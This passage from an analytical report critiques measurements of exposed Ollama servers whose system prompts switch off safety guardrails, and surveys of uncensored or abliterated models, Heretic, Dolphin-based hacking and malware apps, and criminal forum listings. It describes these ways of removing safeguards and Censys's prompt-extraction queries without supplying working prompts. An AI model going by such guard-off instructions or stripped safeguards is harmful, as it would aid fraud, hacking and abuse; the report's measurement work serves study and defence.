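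It is also unclear how many of the 201 hosts stay online and how many appear only briefly. If all 201 belonged to the persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, guard-off prompts would be on 0.9% of that core, eight times the overall rate. If most appeared only once, few people could have relied on them for long as public services, although their owners might have used them privately for months.

SentinelLABS argues that the standardised configurations indicate "a repeatable pattern rather than isolated experimentation". The repeated wording is good evidence that the prompts spread by copying, since 201 operators are unlikely to have written near-identical instructions independently. But operators need not have copied the text deliberately, because everyone who downloads the same Ollama package gets the same stored prompt. The digests in the model lists could help distinguish prompts that came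 with a package from those that operators pasted in themselves, but SentinelLABS does not report such a comparison.

### The figures given to Reuters

SentinelOne, which runs SentinelLABS, and Censys shared the research with Reuters before publishing it. The Reuters story, which Carrier Management reprinted, includes figures that are not in the technical report. The researchers could see system prompts in roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity.

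The story lists the kinds of harm as hacking, hate speech and harassment, violent or gory content, theft of personal data, scams or fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. It does not give a number for any category. It presents them as potential uses because the researchers read configurations, not conversations.

The 7.5% figure is not directly comparable with the 0.11% of hosts that had standardised guard-off prompts, because the two figures measure different things, with different denominators and different criteria for what qualifies.

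| | At least 201 hosts | 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hosts | Models with a visible system prompt |
| What qualifies | Standardised wording that explicitly removes safety guardrails | A prompt that could potentially enable harmful activity |
| Compared with | All 175,108 hosts, which gives 0.11% | About a quarter of the models observed |

The choice of denominator alone makes a large difference. The 0.11% is a share of all hosts in the scan, including those with no visible prompt. The 7.5% covers only models with a visible prompt, and would fall to about 1.9% as a share of all models observed.

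Even the figure of 1.9% of models does not give the share of hosts affected, which depends on how the models are distributed. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 hosts with an average of four models each, and 1,000 of the 4,000 models have visible prompts. If 7.5% of those prompts are potentially harmful, there are 75 of them. They could be on 75 different hosts, or 7.5% of the total, or on four hosts with about 20 such models each, or 0.4%. The real scan included hosts with that many models.

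The Reuters story also leaves unclear whether the researchers counted installed copies, distinct models or sightings. If they counted sightings, the hosts that were always online would dominate the percentage. If they counted distinct models, a package installed on 1,000 hosts would count only once.

The standard for inclusion probably explains much of the remaining gap. A prompt that sets a model up to write scam messages could enable harm without mentioning safety rules, so it could count towards the 7.5% but not the 201. A guard-off prompt that one operator wrote from scratch could also count only towards the 7.5%, because it would not be standardised. Some harmless prompts may also have met the looser standard, such as one that lets a novelist's assistant write violent scenes or one used to generate phishing examples for security training.

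The 7.5% covers a wider group of prompts, which probably includes most of the standardised guard-off prompts, and it depends on judgements that outsiders cannot check. It is therefore not an estimate of how common guard-off prompts are. Carrier Management also mentions "hundreds of instances" in which guardrails were explicitly removed. That matches the definition used to count the 201 hosts and is probably the same finding, stated less precisely.

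### Asking models for their own prompts

In September 2025, Censys sent two questions to every model listed by the 10,600 hosts that remained after it had removed suspected honeypots: "What is your purpose?" and "Could you remind me what your prompt is?" About 1,500 hosts, or one in seven, answered at least one of them. Of these, 1,122 answered both, 371 answered only the question about the prompt, and 76 answered only the one about purpose. Censys could not tell whether the missing answers were due to time-outs or refusals.

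The company then used a method called TLSH to cluster the replies to the question about the prompt. TLSH reduces each text to a short fingerprint. Similar texts get similar fingerprints, so the distance between two fingerprints indicates how different the texts are. Censys grouped replies with a distance of up to 120, which it considered a moderate difference, and got 812 clusters.

Most of the common replies did not contain a system prompt, so 812 is not a count of different system prompts. The largest cluster, with 9.06% of replies, was a stock introduction from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The next was a general statement about being a large language model. The third consisted of replies that the conversation had just started and there was no earlier prompt to recall, apparently because the models interpreted "your prompt" as something the user had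 typed.

The ten largest clusters contained about a third of all replies. Three were versions of the DeepSeek introduction, three were remarks that the conversation had just begun, and two were offers of help with mathematics. The ten clusters therefore held only about five different messages, and the full set of 812 clusters probably also contains many paraphrases. The paraphrase problem from the Mario example thus also occurs in real data, even with a fairly generous threshold.

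Some of the rarer replies look more like real system prompts. One reply quoted a single line that identified the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant. Another gave the prompt as a question about what to consider when choosing a career, which is probably made up. A language model asked for its prompt generates a likely answer, so it can invent a prompt when it has no stored one to repeat.

One reply seems to have mixed real and invented text. It contained a long system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, and gave the date as 21 September 2025. GPT-4 is a closed model, so it could not have been running on someone's Ollama server. But the date fits the time of the experiment, and because a model has no clock, it probably got the date from text the software had placed in its input. Without the stored configuration, an outsider could not tell which of the other sentences came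 from the real prompt.

Asking a model about its purpose can still reveal something about how its operator uses it. When Censys searched the answers for the word "God", it found a model that replied with a verse from the Gospel of John, which suggested a religious chatbot. Other models said their purpose was to help with mental health. These answers are weak evidence of a prompt's exact wording, but they may reflect instructions that a scanner would miss if it read only the system field.

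Censys does not report searching the replies for guard-off wording, so the experiment gives no second estimate to compare with the 201 hosts. Such an estimate would also have been unreliable, because a guard-off prompt can tell the model to keep its instructions secret or stay in character, and a model that obeys would give a misleading answer. A model without a guard-off prompt could also invent one. Researchers could measure both errors by asking the same questions of models whose stored prompts they had already read.

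## What scans cannot see

A scanner can read a system prompt only if it can reach the server, the software returns stored settings to strangers, and the operator stored the prompt in those settings. Many deployments do not meet all three conditions. Researchers also disagree widely about the number of exposed hosts, so the share with a guard-off prompt depends partly on whose count one uses.

### Prompts that never reach a scanner

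Private machines are probably the largest gap. Ollama's default setting keeps scanners out, and so does a firewall or a password-protected proxy. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, says more than 8.9 million developers use Ollama. If each had one machine, the 175,108 hosts that SentinelLABS recorded over 293 days would be about 2% of those machines. Tunguz does not define "use", and some of these developers may run only Ollama's cloud models. But even if his figure is several times too high, scans miss most installations.

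Even a scanner that can reach a server may miss the system prompt, because the prompt may be sent with each request rather than stored in the server's settings. Decoy servers run by Elzer and colleagues received 172 system prompts this way, all instructing the model to pretend to be a particular, more capable model. A scan of stored settings would have found none of them. These prompts came from strangers, so they don't show what operators' own applications send.

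Hosted services hide their prompts too. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described criminal chatbots built on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, told the site that the sellers used system prompts to define how the models behaved. Customers see the chatbot but not the prompt, which sits in the seller's software. The model may run on its developer's own servers, which an Ollama scan would not cover.

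### What other server software discloses

Ollama is only one way to run a model. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, the published version of their 2025 preprint, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of software. They took 158 types of request from the software's documentation and recorded which services answered them. They first probed a sample of the Ollama services, then all 155,423.

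| Software | What it does | Services found | Services that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Stores and runs models | 155,423 | 22,831 | 14.7% |
| llama.cpp | Runs compressed models on ordinary hardware | 4,234 | 319 | 7.5% |
| vLLM | Runs models for many users at once | 6,077 | 19 | 0.3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page in front of a model server | 37,242 | 7 | 0.02% |

These rates count an answer to any request, so they do not measure prompt disclosure. Ollama's "show" request can return a stored prompt, and 15,452 services (9.9%) answered it. A scanner needs a model's name to send that request, but only 7,001 services answered the request for the list of names, so some of the 15,452 answers may have been error messages. Hou and colleagues do not report how many of the answers contained a system prompt.

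With vLLM and llama.cpp, the calling program usually supplies the system prompt, so the server may have no stored prompt to return. The llama.cpp servers did return other information, including, in one case, the full path of the model file, which contained the model's name.

The denominator of the llama.cpp percentage is also doubtful. More than half of the 4,234 services were under nine web domains with names like nellasushi.es and dj-omega.pl. Hou and colleagues found that these domains hosted thousands of services on a handful of addresses and belonged to no known AI provider. They suspect that the hosting was automated from a template. If none of the 319 answers came from those domains, about 16% of the remaining llama.cpp services answered, a slightly higher share than for Ollama.

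Open WebUI is the most important omission. An operator can save a system prompt in its settings, which it then sends to the model server with each request. The settings are normally behind a login. Hou and colleagues take its very low response rate as a sign of stricter protection. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports roughly 63,000 public Open WebUI deployments in May 2026, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 for Ollama. Public chat pages whose prompts are hidden may therefore outnumber public servers whose prompts can be read. CyberDesserts also suggests that vLLM rarely appears in scans because companies tend to put it behind a proxy.

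### Why host counts differ so much

Counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000. Cisco produced the lowest count using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Insecure Stack repeated the query seven months later and found more than 25,000 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, 2026). At the high end, Elzer and colleagues cite *Ollama in the Wild*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Li and colleagues, who recorded 152,137 endpoints over 362 days.

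| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | Services listed by the search engine FOFA |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Hosts listed by Shodan |
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | Hosts in a one-day snapshot |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers with no authentication |
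| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Hosts listed by Shodan |
| Xu and colleagues | Over 362 days | 152,137 | All endpoints seen during the period |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | 175,108 | All hosts seen during the period |

The FOFA figure counts entries in an index, not services online at one time, and only 22,831 of those services answered when Hou and colleagues probed them. That is close to the unfiltered Censys figure. The port numbers also suggest that many FOFA entries were not ordinary Ollama servers. Only 32,355 (21%) were on Ollama's usual port, whereas CyberDesserts found 79.8% of Shodan's Ollama hosts there, and Censys found most of its hosts there too. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated an average false-positive rate of 2.8% across all the software. But they checked features such as banners and page headers, which a decoy or an outdated index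 entry could also have.

The two largest remaining figures are cumulative. They include every address at which the researchers saw Ollama during the study, even if it was online for an hour. Suppose that N servers are online at any time and that each address stays in use for T days on average before another replaces it. About N/T new addresses then appear each day, so a study lasting D days records a total of

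C = N × (1 + D/T)

With LeakIX's 12,269 servers online at a time, addresses would need to last about 32 days on average to produce 152,137 in 362 days. With 25,000 online, they would need to last about 71 days. Both are plausible, so the cumulative and snapshot counts can describe the same population. (The formula assumes that the population is stable and that the scans miss nothing.)

Scans also count addresses rather than machines, and many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A home server that got a new address every week would appear as about 42 hosts over the 293 days of the SentinelLABS study. Address changes may explain some of the roughly 63,000 hosts (36%) that appeared only once. Others could have been laptops, or cloud machines rented for a few hours.

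Changing addresses also affect what the typical exposed host looks like. LeakIX says its servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and lists Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo as the top hosting networks, though those four account for only a third of its total. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks. A snapshot favours machines that are always on, which are often in data centres, while a cumulative count gives extra weight to home connections whose addresses change. SentinelLABS draws a similar distinction in its own data, where the host count looks residential but the always-on machines behave more like cloud services.

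Differences in coverage can also look like growth. Insecure Stack accepts that Shodan's indexing had improved but argues that this could not explain a 22-fold increase. But in the month that Cisco found 1,139 hosts on Shodan, Censys found 21,100, so Shodan had apparently listed only about one in 19 of the hosts that Censys detected. Compared with the unfiltered Censys figure, 25,000 hosts is an increase of less than a fifth. Elzer and colleagues cited a Shodan count of nearly 20,000 in September 2026, which does not suggest rapid growth since April.

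These differences can easily lead to a misleading rate. The 201 hosts with standardised guard-off prompts are 0.11% of SentinelLABS's total. Dividing 201 by LeakIX's 12,269 servers would give 1.6%, but that would compare hosts collected over 293 days with servers online at one time. Both numbers in a valid rate must come from the same set of hosts over the same period.

Not every host with a stored prompt is in use. Insecure Stack checked 254 hosts in EU countries at different times of day and found a model loaded in memory on only 8% to 12% of them. The rest were reachable but idle. A scan counts a guard-off prompt on an idle server the same as one that hundreds of people use every day.

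### Decoys in the count

Censys dropped about half of its hosts as suspected honeypots. Hou and colleagues received answers from 309 of 877 randomly sampled Ollama services, but discarded 175 of them as generic replies with no useful content. This reduced the response rate from 35.2% to 15.3%, close to the rate for all 155,423 services. They suggest that the generic replies came from default settings, placeholder pages or defences against probing, and did not suspect decoys as Censys did. Some of these services may have been ordinary installations with default settings.

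The Censys rule, which excludes hosts with more than 45 services, works best against decoys that imitate many kinds of software at once. It would miss decoys built specifically to imitate AI servers. Elzer and colleagues exposed only Ollama's usual port on theirs, listed believable models, and delayed replies to match a real server's speed. CyberDesserts' research deployment exposed 13 services, also well under the limit. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that answers every request from a stock of prepared replies and never runs a model.

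Most decoys probably have no guard-off prompt, so they increase the number of hosts without adding to the 201 that have one. SentinelLABS does not mention filtering out decoys. If half of its hosts were such decoys, the share of real hosts with guard-off prompts would double to 0.23%. But someone could set up a decoy with a guard-off prompt as bait, and a scanner would count it as a real case.

### Bounds on the share of harmful prompts

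The 7.5% that Carrier Management reports is the share of potentially harmful prompts among the quarter of models whose prompts were visible. To estimate the share among all the observed models, one also has to know the share among the other three quarters. If that unknown share is q, the overall share is

0.25 × 0.075 + 0.75 × q

The overall share is 1.9% if none of the other models had a harmful prompt (q = 0) and 76.9% if all of them did (q = 1). Without an assumption about q, the data are compatible with any share in between.

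The bounds are 75 percentage points apart because the researchers could not see a prompt for 75% of the models. Scanning ten times as many hosts would leave the same gap if prompts were visible for the same share of models. A larger scan would reduce sampling error, but that is a minor problem here.

The upper bound is logically possible but hardly realistic, because it assumes that every model without a visible prompt runs under a harmful one, including small test models that nobody uses.

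The width of the range also depends on which prompts are counted. Many of the models without a visible prompt probably had no stored prompt, since Ollama omits an empty system field. If that is true of nearly all of them, close to 1.9% of observed models had a harmful stored prompt, with little uncertainty apart from how the researchers judged harm. The range becomes wide only when it also covers prompts that applications send with their requests. The published figures do not distinguish an empty field from a failed request, so it is unclear how far the 1.9% estimate for stored prompts can be trusted.

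These bounds apply only to models on exposed Ollama hosts. Researchers have seen such a small fraction of the prompts across all Ollama installations, including private ones, that the bounds for all of them would be close to 0% and 100%.

### Which way the bias might run

Treating 7.5% as the share among all models assumes that harmful and harmless prompts are equally likely to be visible. But the visible quarter is not a random sample. Visibility depends on whether operators open the server, which software they use and where they put the prompt, and each of these choices may be related to what they use the model for.

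The table shows the effect of unequal visibility by keeping the visible prompts as reported and changing only the assumption about the rest.

| Assumption | Harmful share among all observed models |
|---|---|
| No model without a visible prompt has a harmful one | 1.9% |
| Harmful prompts are twice as likely to be visible as harmless ones | 3.9% |
| Both are equally likely to be visible | 7.5% |
| Harmful prompts are half as likely to be visible | 14.0% |
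| Harmful prompts are a fifth as likely to be visible | 28.8% |
| Every model without a visible prompt has a harmful one | 76.9% |

(For this purpose, a model that runs with no system prompt counts as having a harmless one.)

Harmful prompts are probably more visible than harmless ones. Someone who wants to share a model that seldom refuses has to store the prompt that turns off its safeguards in the package, or it won't reach the people who download it. A company that builds an assistant for its customers is more likely to keep the prompt in its application, where developers can change it without rebuilding the model. Many people also run a standard model with no system prompt. Harmful prompts would therefore be less common among models without a visible prompt than among the rest.

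Scans may, however, miss some harmful prompts. A person who knows that a prompt is incriminating has a reason to put the server behind a password. The sellers of the chatbots that The Record described had a commercial reason to keep their prompts private. People who want explicit or violent role-play may type their instructions into a chat page such as Open WebUI, which would send them with each request. Some of these prompts would count as potentially harmful, because the researchers' categories included violent and gory content.

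Ordinary applications probably far outnumber criminal services, so 7.5% seems more likely to overstate than understate the share among all observed models. Private role-play could change that if it makes up a large part of these servers' use, but nobody has measured how common it is on exposed hosts.

The narrower count of 201 hosts has its own selection problem. It favours published prompts, because those are the ones that spread by copying.

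### When "at least" holds

SentinelLABS describes its count of 201 hosts with uncensored system prompts as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the count, because finding more of these prompts could only increase it. The share of all deployments that use them could rise or fall, however, because a wider search would also find more deployments without them.

Suppose a survey added a million private installations to the 175,108 hosts. If 500 of those installations had standardised guard-off prompts, the count would rise from 201 to 701, but the rate would fall from 0.11% to 0.06%. If 5,000 did, the rate would rise to 0.44%. The scan data cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

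A percentage can also be a lower bound when the list of hosts is fixed. If all 175,108 hosts were real and distinct, at least 0.11% of them had a standardised guard-off prompt at some point. But removing any decoys and repeated addresses would shorten the list, and could also reduce the count of 201 hosts with such a prompt.

A single home server with an uncensored system prompt and a changing IP address could appear several times among the 201. SentinelLABS does not explain how it handled such cases, so it is safest to read the figure as 201 addresses and possibly fewer machines.

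Strangers may also have written some of the stored prompts. Elzer and colleagues recorded 121 attempts from 16 addresses to create models on their decoys. The count of 201 is still a minimum for addresses that returned an uncensored prompt, but it may overstate the number of operators who chose one.

### A study that would narrow the range

A better scan would list the hosts online on one day, draw a large random sample and request the details of every model on each sampled host. It would distinguish models with a stored prompt from those with an empty prompt field and those that failed to reply. Repeating the scan on many days would show what share of hosts have a guard-off prompt at a typical moment, which a cumulative count cannot show.

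Researchers could avoid counting the same machine twice by comparing the lists of models that Ollama returns. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the list gives each model's last modification time to the nanosecond. Two addresses that share several of these times are very likely the same machine, or copies of the same disk image. Decoys with a fixed list of models might also stand out, because the same times would appear at many unrelated addresses.

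Researchers should also test how much their own scan misses. They could set up servers with known guard-off prompts, including some in Chinese and some in the chat template, and see how many the scan finds and labels correctly. CyberDesserts' deployment is a small example: within 72 hours, Censys had catalogued six of its 13 services and Shodan only one. If researchers knew their own scan's detection rates, they could correct their counts instead of just calling them lower bounds.

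None of this would reveal prompts that arrive with requests. To study those, researchers need operators' cooperation, perhaps through an optional tool that classifies prompts on the operator's own machine and returns only the category. The tool would have to cover prompts typed into chat pages as well as those in Ollama. Researchers would also have to invite operators at random, because those who came forward on their own would probably be unusually comfortable with having their prompts checked.

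Even a modest study of this kind would greatly narrow the uncertainty. Suppose researchers checked a random 400 of the models without a visible prompt and found harmful prompts on 7.5% of them. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the estimated share of all models with harmful prompts would narrow from between 1.9% and 76.9% to between about 5.6% and 9.4%.

Getting operators to take part would be difficult. If only 60% of those invited agreed, and nothing were known about the others, the bounds would widen to about 5% and 35%, even before accounting for sampling error. Operators with guard-off prompts would probably be among the least willing.

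## Public repositories of uncensored models and the applications built on them

Researchers can study public repositories without operators' cooperation. Registries such as Hugging Face show which uncensored models people publish, how the publishers describe them and who copies them. GitHub, where developers share code, hosts some of the applications built on those models. Authors often state in these repositories what a model or program is for, which a server's configuration seldom reveals. But published models and programs may go unused, so repository data measure supply and stated purpose rather than use.

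### How 10a Labs counted models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 repositories, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into groups:

| GPT-5's label | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
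| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merge, which blends the weights of several models | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately changed, for example by abliteration or retraining. A compressed copy repackages an existing uncensored model so that it runs on ordinary hardware. The survey covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts repositories, so two people who abliterate the same model add two originals to the count.

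No human checked GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how many were wrong or how many uncensored models its search missed. It also did not search other registries, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

### Who makes the models and who copies them

At least 1,055 accounts published original models, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). The three may not be independent, because RichardErkhov's owner claims to belong to "Team mradermacher".

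Mradermacher takes public requests for models to compress, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. RichardErkhov converts models of all kinds. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of RichardErkhov's. The 6% figure does not match the survey's own data, in which 364 of RichardErkhov's more than 26,000 models are uncensored, or 1.4%. If 10a Labs calculated both shares the same way, the 80% figure may also be too high, and mradermacher may be more of a general conversion service than it appears.

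Copies are also unevenly distributed around the survey's average of 2.4 per original. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of them, an average of more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about two copies.

Production rose sharply after Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, in late 2025. Abliteration had required specialised code and some knowledge of a model's internals, but Heretic reduced it to a single command. The survey contains no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. Output rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

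Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. It was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 without it, and the 155 alone is well above the earlier 89. New base models and wider interest may have contributed. Deletions could also exaggerate the increase, because 10a Labs could not find older models that their authors had removed before its search.

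Easier abliteration gives people less reason to use guard-off prompts. When changing the weights took expertise, a prompt was the only method most people could manage on their own. Now they can change the weights with one command or download a model that someone else has changed. If more operators use these models, scans for guard-off wording will miss a growing share of the servers whose models seldom refuse.

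Producers mostly modify popular models. Llama accounts for 52% of the Western-origin repositories in the survey and Qwen for 80% of the Chinese-origin ones, and both are also the leading families on exposed Ollama hosts. The Chinese-origin share of new repositories grew from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the growth to the availability of Qwen rather than a preference for Chinese models.

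### Applications on GitHub

To find applications, 10a Labs searched GitHub by model name, application keyword and topic tag. From 44,705 candidates, it kept 1,643 repositories that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

The Dolphin family, created by Eric Hartford, powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the Ollama library, which lets a developer install Dolphin with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

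New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, so Heretic cannot have started it. 10a Labs plausibly links the acceleration to the maturing of Ollama's library. But the survey does not compare these applications with language-model applications in general, so the increase could simply reflect developers publishing more applications of every kind.

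General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Most of the applications have attracted little attention. GitHub users have bookmarked, or "starred", the 1,643 applications about 11,600 times in total, an average of seven times each. The 109 applications that use huihui-ai's models received 4,264 of those stars.

10a Labs labelled 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they are for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It labelled none as benign, so a program that summarises documents with Dolphin counts as ambiguous. 10a Labs argues that the choice of an uncensored model is deliberate even in these cases, but a developer may have picked Dolphin for convenience,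 and some of the applications only recommend such a model.

The malicious label is also broad. The survey lists 257 cybersecurity tools, nine malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories, a total of 358 if each application has only one functional category. Even if all 358 are malicious, at least 53 malicious applications must belong to other categories, such as chatbots.

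Classification errors matter more for the application count than for the model count, because most candidate repositories were irrelevant. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 43,000 irrelevant repositories, it would add about 430 false positives, a quarter of the final total. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some Chinese and Japanese searches, so the survey probably undercounts applications in those languages.

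### Malicious purpose without further changes to the model

In the survey's most important finding for system prompts, 10a Labs describes the cybersecurity tools and malware generators as ordinary applications built on models that others had already uncensored. Their developers add the malicious purpose through prompts, connections to other software and interface design, without altering the model further.

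One GitHub user maintained a hacking chatbot with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both running on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. Someone else could use the same weights to summarise contracts. The instructions in each application would distinguish these uses, but Dolphin's download count or refusal rate would not.

These instructions need not be guard-off prompts. A developer whose model seldom refuses has little need to say that its safety rules don't apply, and can simply tell it to write phishing emails. A host with such a prompt would not be among the 201 that SentinelLABS counted.

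Scans also miss prompts stored in an application's own code, though anyone can read them if the code is in a public GitHub repository. The survey does not publish the prompts, and it does not report how many applications contain wording meant to turn off safeguards or how often the malicious purpose comes from the prompt. The finding is based on a general description of the tools and one detailed case.

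10a Labs selected applications that use uncensored models, so it also excluded those that combine a guard-off prompt with an unmodified model. To count those applications, researchers would have to search application code and published Modelfiles for the prompt's wording, regardless of which model is used.

Companies also use uncensored models. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use that model or Venice's service. Another 110 applications connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use them without installing anything.

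### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

Many authors describe their models incompletely, so searches for words like "uncensored" miss some models and wrongly include others. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used relationships between models to fill the gaps. For example, one model's description does not indicate whether the model has safeguards, but its metadata names a training dataset full of harmful content and its parent model is uncensored, so it is probably uncensored too.

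The researchers collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face, with data up to 1 July 2025. They linked each one to the models and datasets its author had derived it from. An existing language model then turned each description and configuration file into a list of 4,096 numbers. People labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as censored and 171 datasets by type, and the researchers trained a graph attention network on these examples.

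To classify a model v, the network combines the information about its neighbours in the graph:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is the list of numbers for a neighbour u, W is a matrix that the network learns, and α(v,u) is the weight given to that neighbour. The network gives each neighbour a relevance score e(v,u) and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σ exp(e(v,k))

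The sum in the second formula runs over all of v's neighbours k. Suppose a model has two neighbours, a harmful training dataset with a score of 2 and an ordinary parent model with a score of 0. The dataset gets a weight of about 0.88 and the parent about 0.12, so the dataset has much more influence on the result. A final step turns the combined numbers into a probability that the model is uncensored.

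The network labelled 11,598 models, 68% of the collection, as uncensored. This percentage does not represent Hugging Face as a whole, because the researchers found most of the models by searching for terms such as "uncensored".

The network correctly classified 98.85% of the labelled models held out from its training, compared with 85.43% for Llama 3.3 70B given the same metadata and 74.18% for keyword matching. The result suggests that a language model's unchecked labels can contain a fair number of errors. This may apply to the labels in the 10a Labs survey, although they came from GPT-5, a stronger model than Llama.

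The network is probably less accurate on models with vague descriptions, which are harder to classify than its examples. Its uncensored examples came from a directory of such models or carried an "uncensored" tag, while its censored examples came from official organisations that described their safety training. The network also misclassified one safety-trained Llama model as uncensored, and the researchers suspect that disclaimers in model descriptions cause such errors.

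Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models labelled uncensored on 55 harmful prompts each. They confirmed all 84 labels, although the models still refused about three prompts in ten on average. They sampled 12 models from each of four production methods and apparently added some of the parent models, so the sample does not represent the whole list, about three quarters of which is compressed copies.

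### What counts as uncensored

Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. This includes models that were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list, with 19,975,745 downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1. It is a general-purpose base model that never had safeguards, and developers build their own assistants from it.

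Several other models near the top of the list are similar. The list averages 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for 72.6 million of those downloads, or 40%. One of them, gpt-neo-125m, has 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Mistral-7B. Some of the models appeared on Hugging Face in March 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

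The broad definition is reasonable for a study of what criminals could use, because someone who wants harmful text does not care whether a model's refusals were removed or never trained in. EleutherAI's GPT-J, another model on the list, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. But the definition is too broad for measuring demand for models without safeguards, since most people who downloaded Mistral-7B-v0.1 were probably not looking for one.

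In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched for terms that suggest a model's refusals were deliberately removed, such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and forms of "abliterated". He found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million downloads in total. Those with download data averaged about 5,500 each, roughly a third of the average in Lin and colleagues' list. His search also included "roleplay", so some of these models may be for fiction, with their refusals unchanged. Together, the repositories had only slightly more downloads than one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

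Lin and colleagues define malicious purpose broadly too. They searched the metadata for words describing each model's capabilities and found 3,446 models for sexual or other adult role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. A model can appear in more than one group. They call all ten of their categories "malicious functionalities", including one for medical advice and anatomy and another for self-harm and mental health. But a developer may make a medical model answer more freely because ordinary models refuse legitimate questions. The metadata is better evidence of what developers advertise than of how people use the models.

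### Applications on the web and in criminal forums

The same study found 229 GitHub applications that used an uncensored model, after two security professionals reviewed 1,045 repositories by hand over seven days. The reviewers judged most of the applications to be locally hosted programs with benign purposes and labelled 14, or 6%, as malicious. Of those 14, eleven were for adult role-play and three for adult stories.

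The gap between this 6% and the 25% in the 10a Labs survey does not show that malicious applications became more common. 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as model names, which would bring in more hacking tools, and it had no benign category. Its sample is more recent and seven times as large, but Lin and colleagues' labels are more reliable because two people had to agree on each one.

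To study commercial services, Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored content. Filtering and manual review reduced these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. The researchers then looked for the underlying models in settings pages, online discussions and network traffic. They identified models for 65 services, of which 52 offered at least one uncensored open-weight model.

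Of the 52 services, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 8 adult stories, and 10 hacking help or malicious code, with some offering more than one of these. The study treats adult role-play as a cybercriminal activity, although the role-play includes both criminal material involving children and fiction that is legal for adults in many countries. The 10 hacking services are clearer evidence of harmful purpose, though security professionals also use offensive tools to test their own systems.

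Most of the services (71%) also offered closed or safety-trained models, so their customers were not always using an uncensored one. Some services concealed which models they ran. Muah.AI, for example, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)".

Criminal forums provide more direct evidence of intent, but much less of it. The researchers collected 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums by searching for the names of uncensored models. After they removed irrelevant matches, 32 listings remained, which mentioned 61 such models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to products such as WormGPT, and at least one provided a ready-made script.

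These 32 listings are a minimum for the three forums, since sellers who did not name their model would not appear. A listing is also an advertisement, so it does not show how many people bought the product or whether the product used the model named.

*Malla* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same four researchers, examined 212 malicious services and identified eight underlying models. Some services used uncensored models and others relied on jailbreak prompts, so sellers were already writing prompts to get around safeguards before the larger registry studies appeared. The newer study's forum search would miss most of these services because it covered only the names of uncensored models.

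### Counts from the registry

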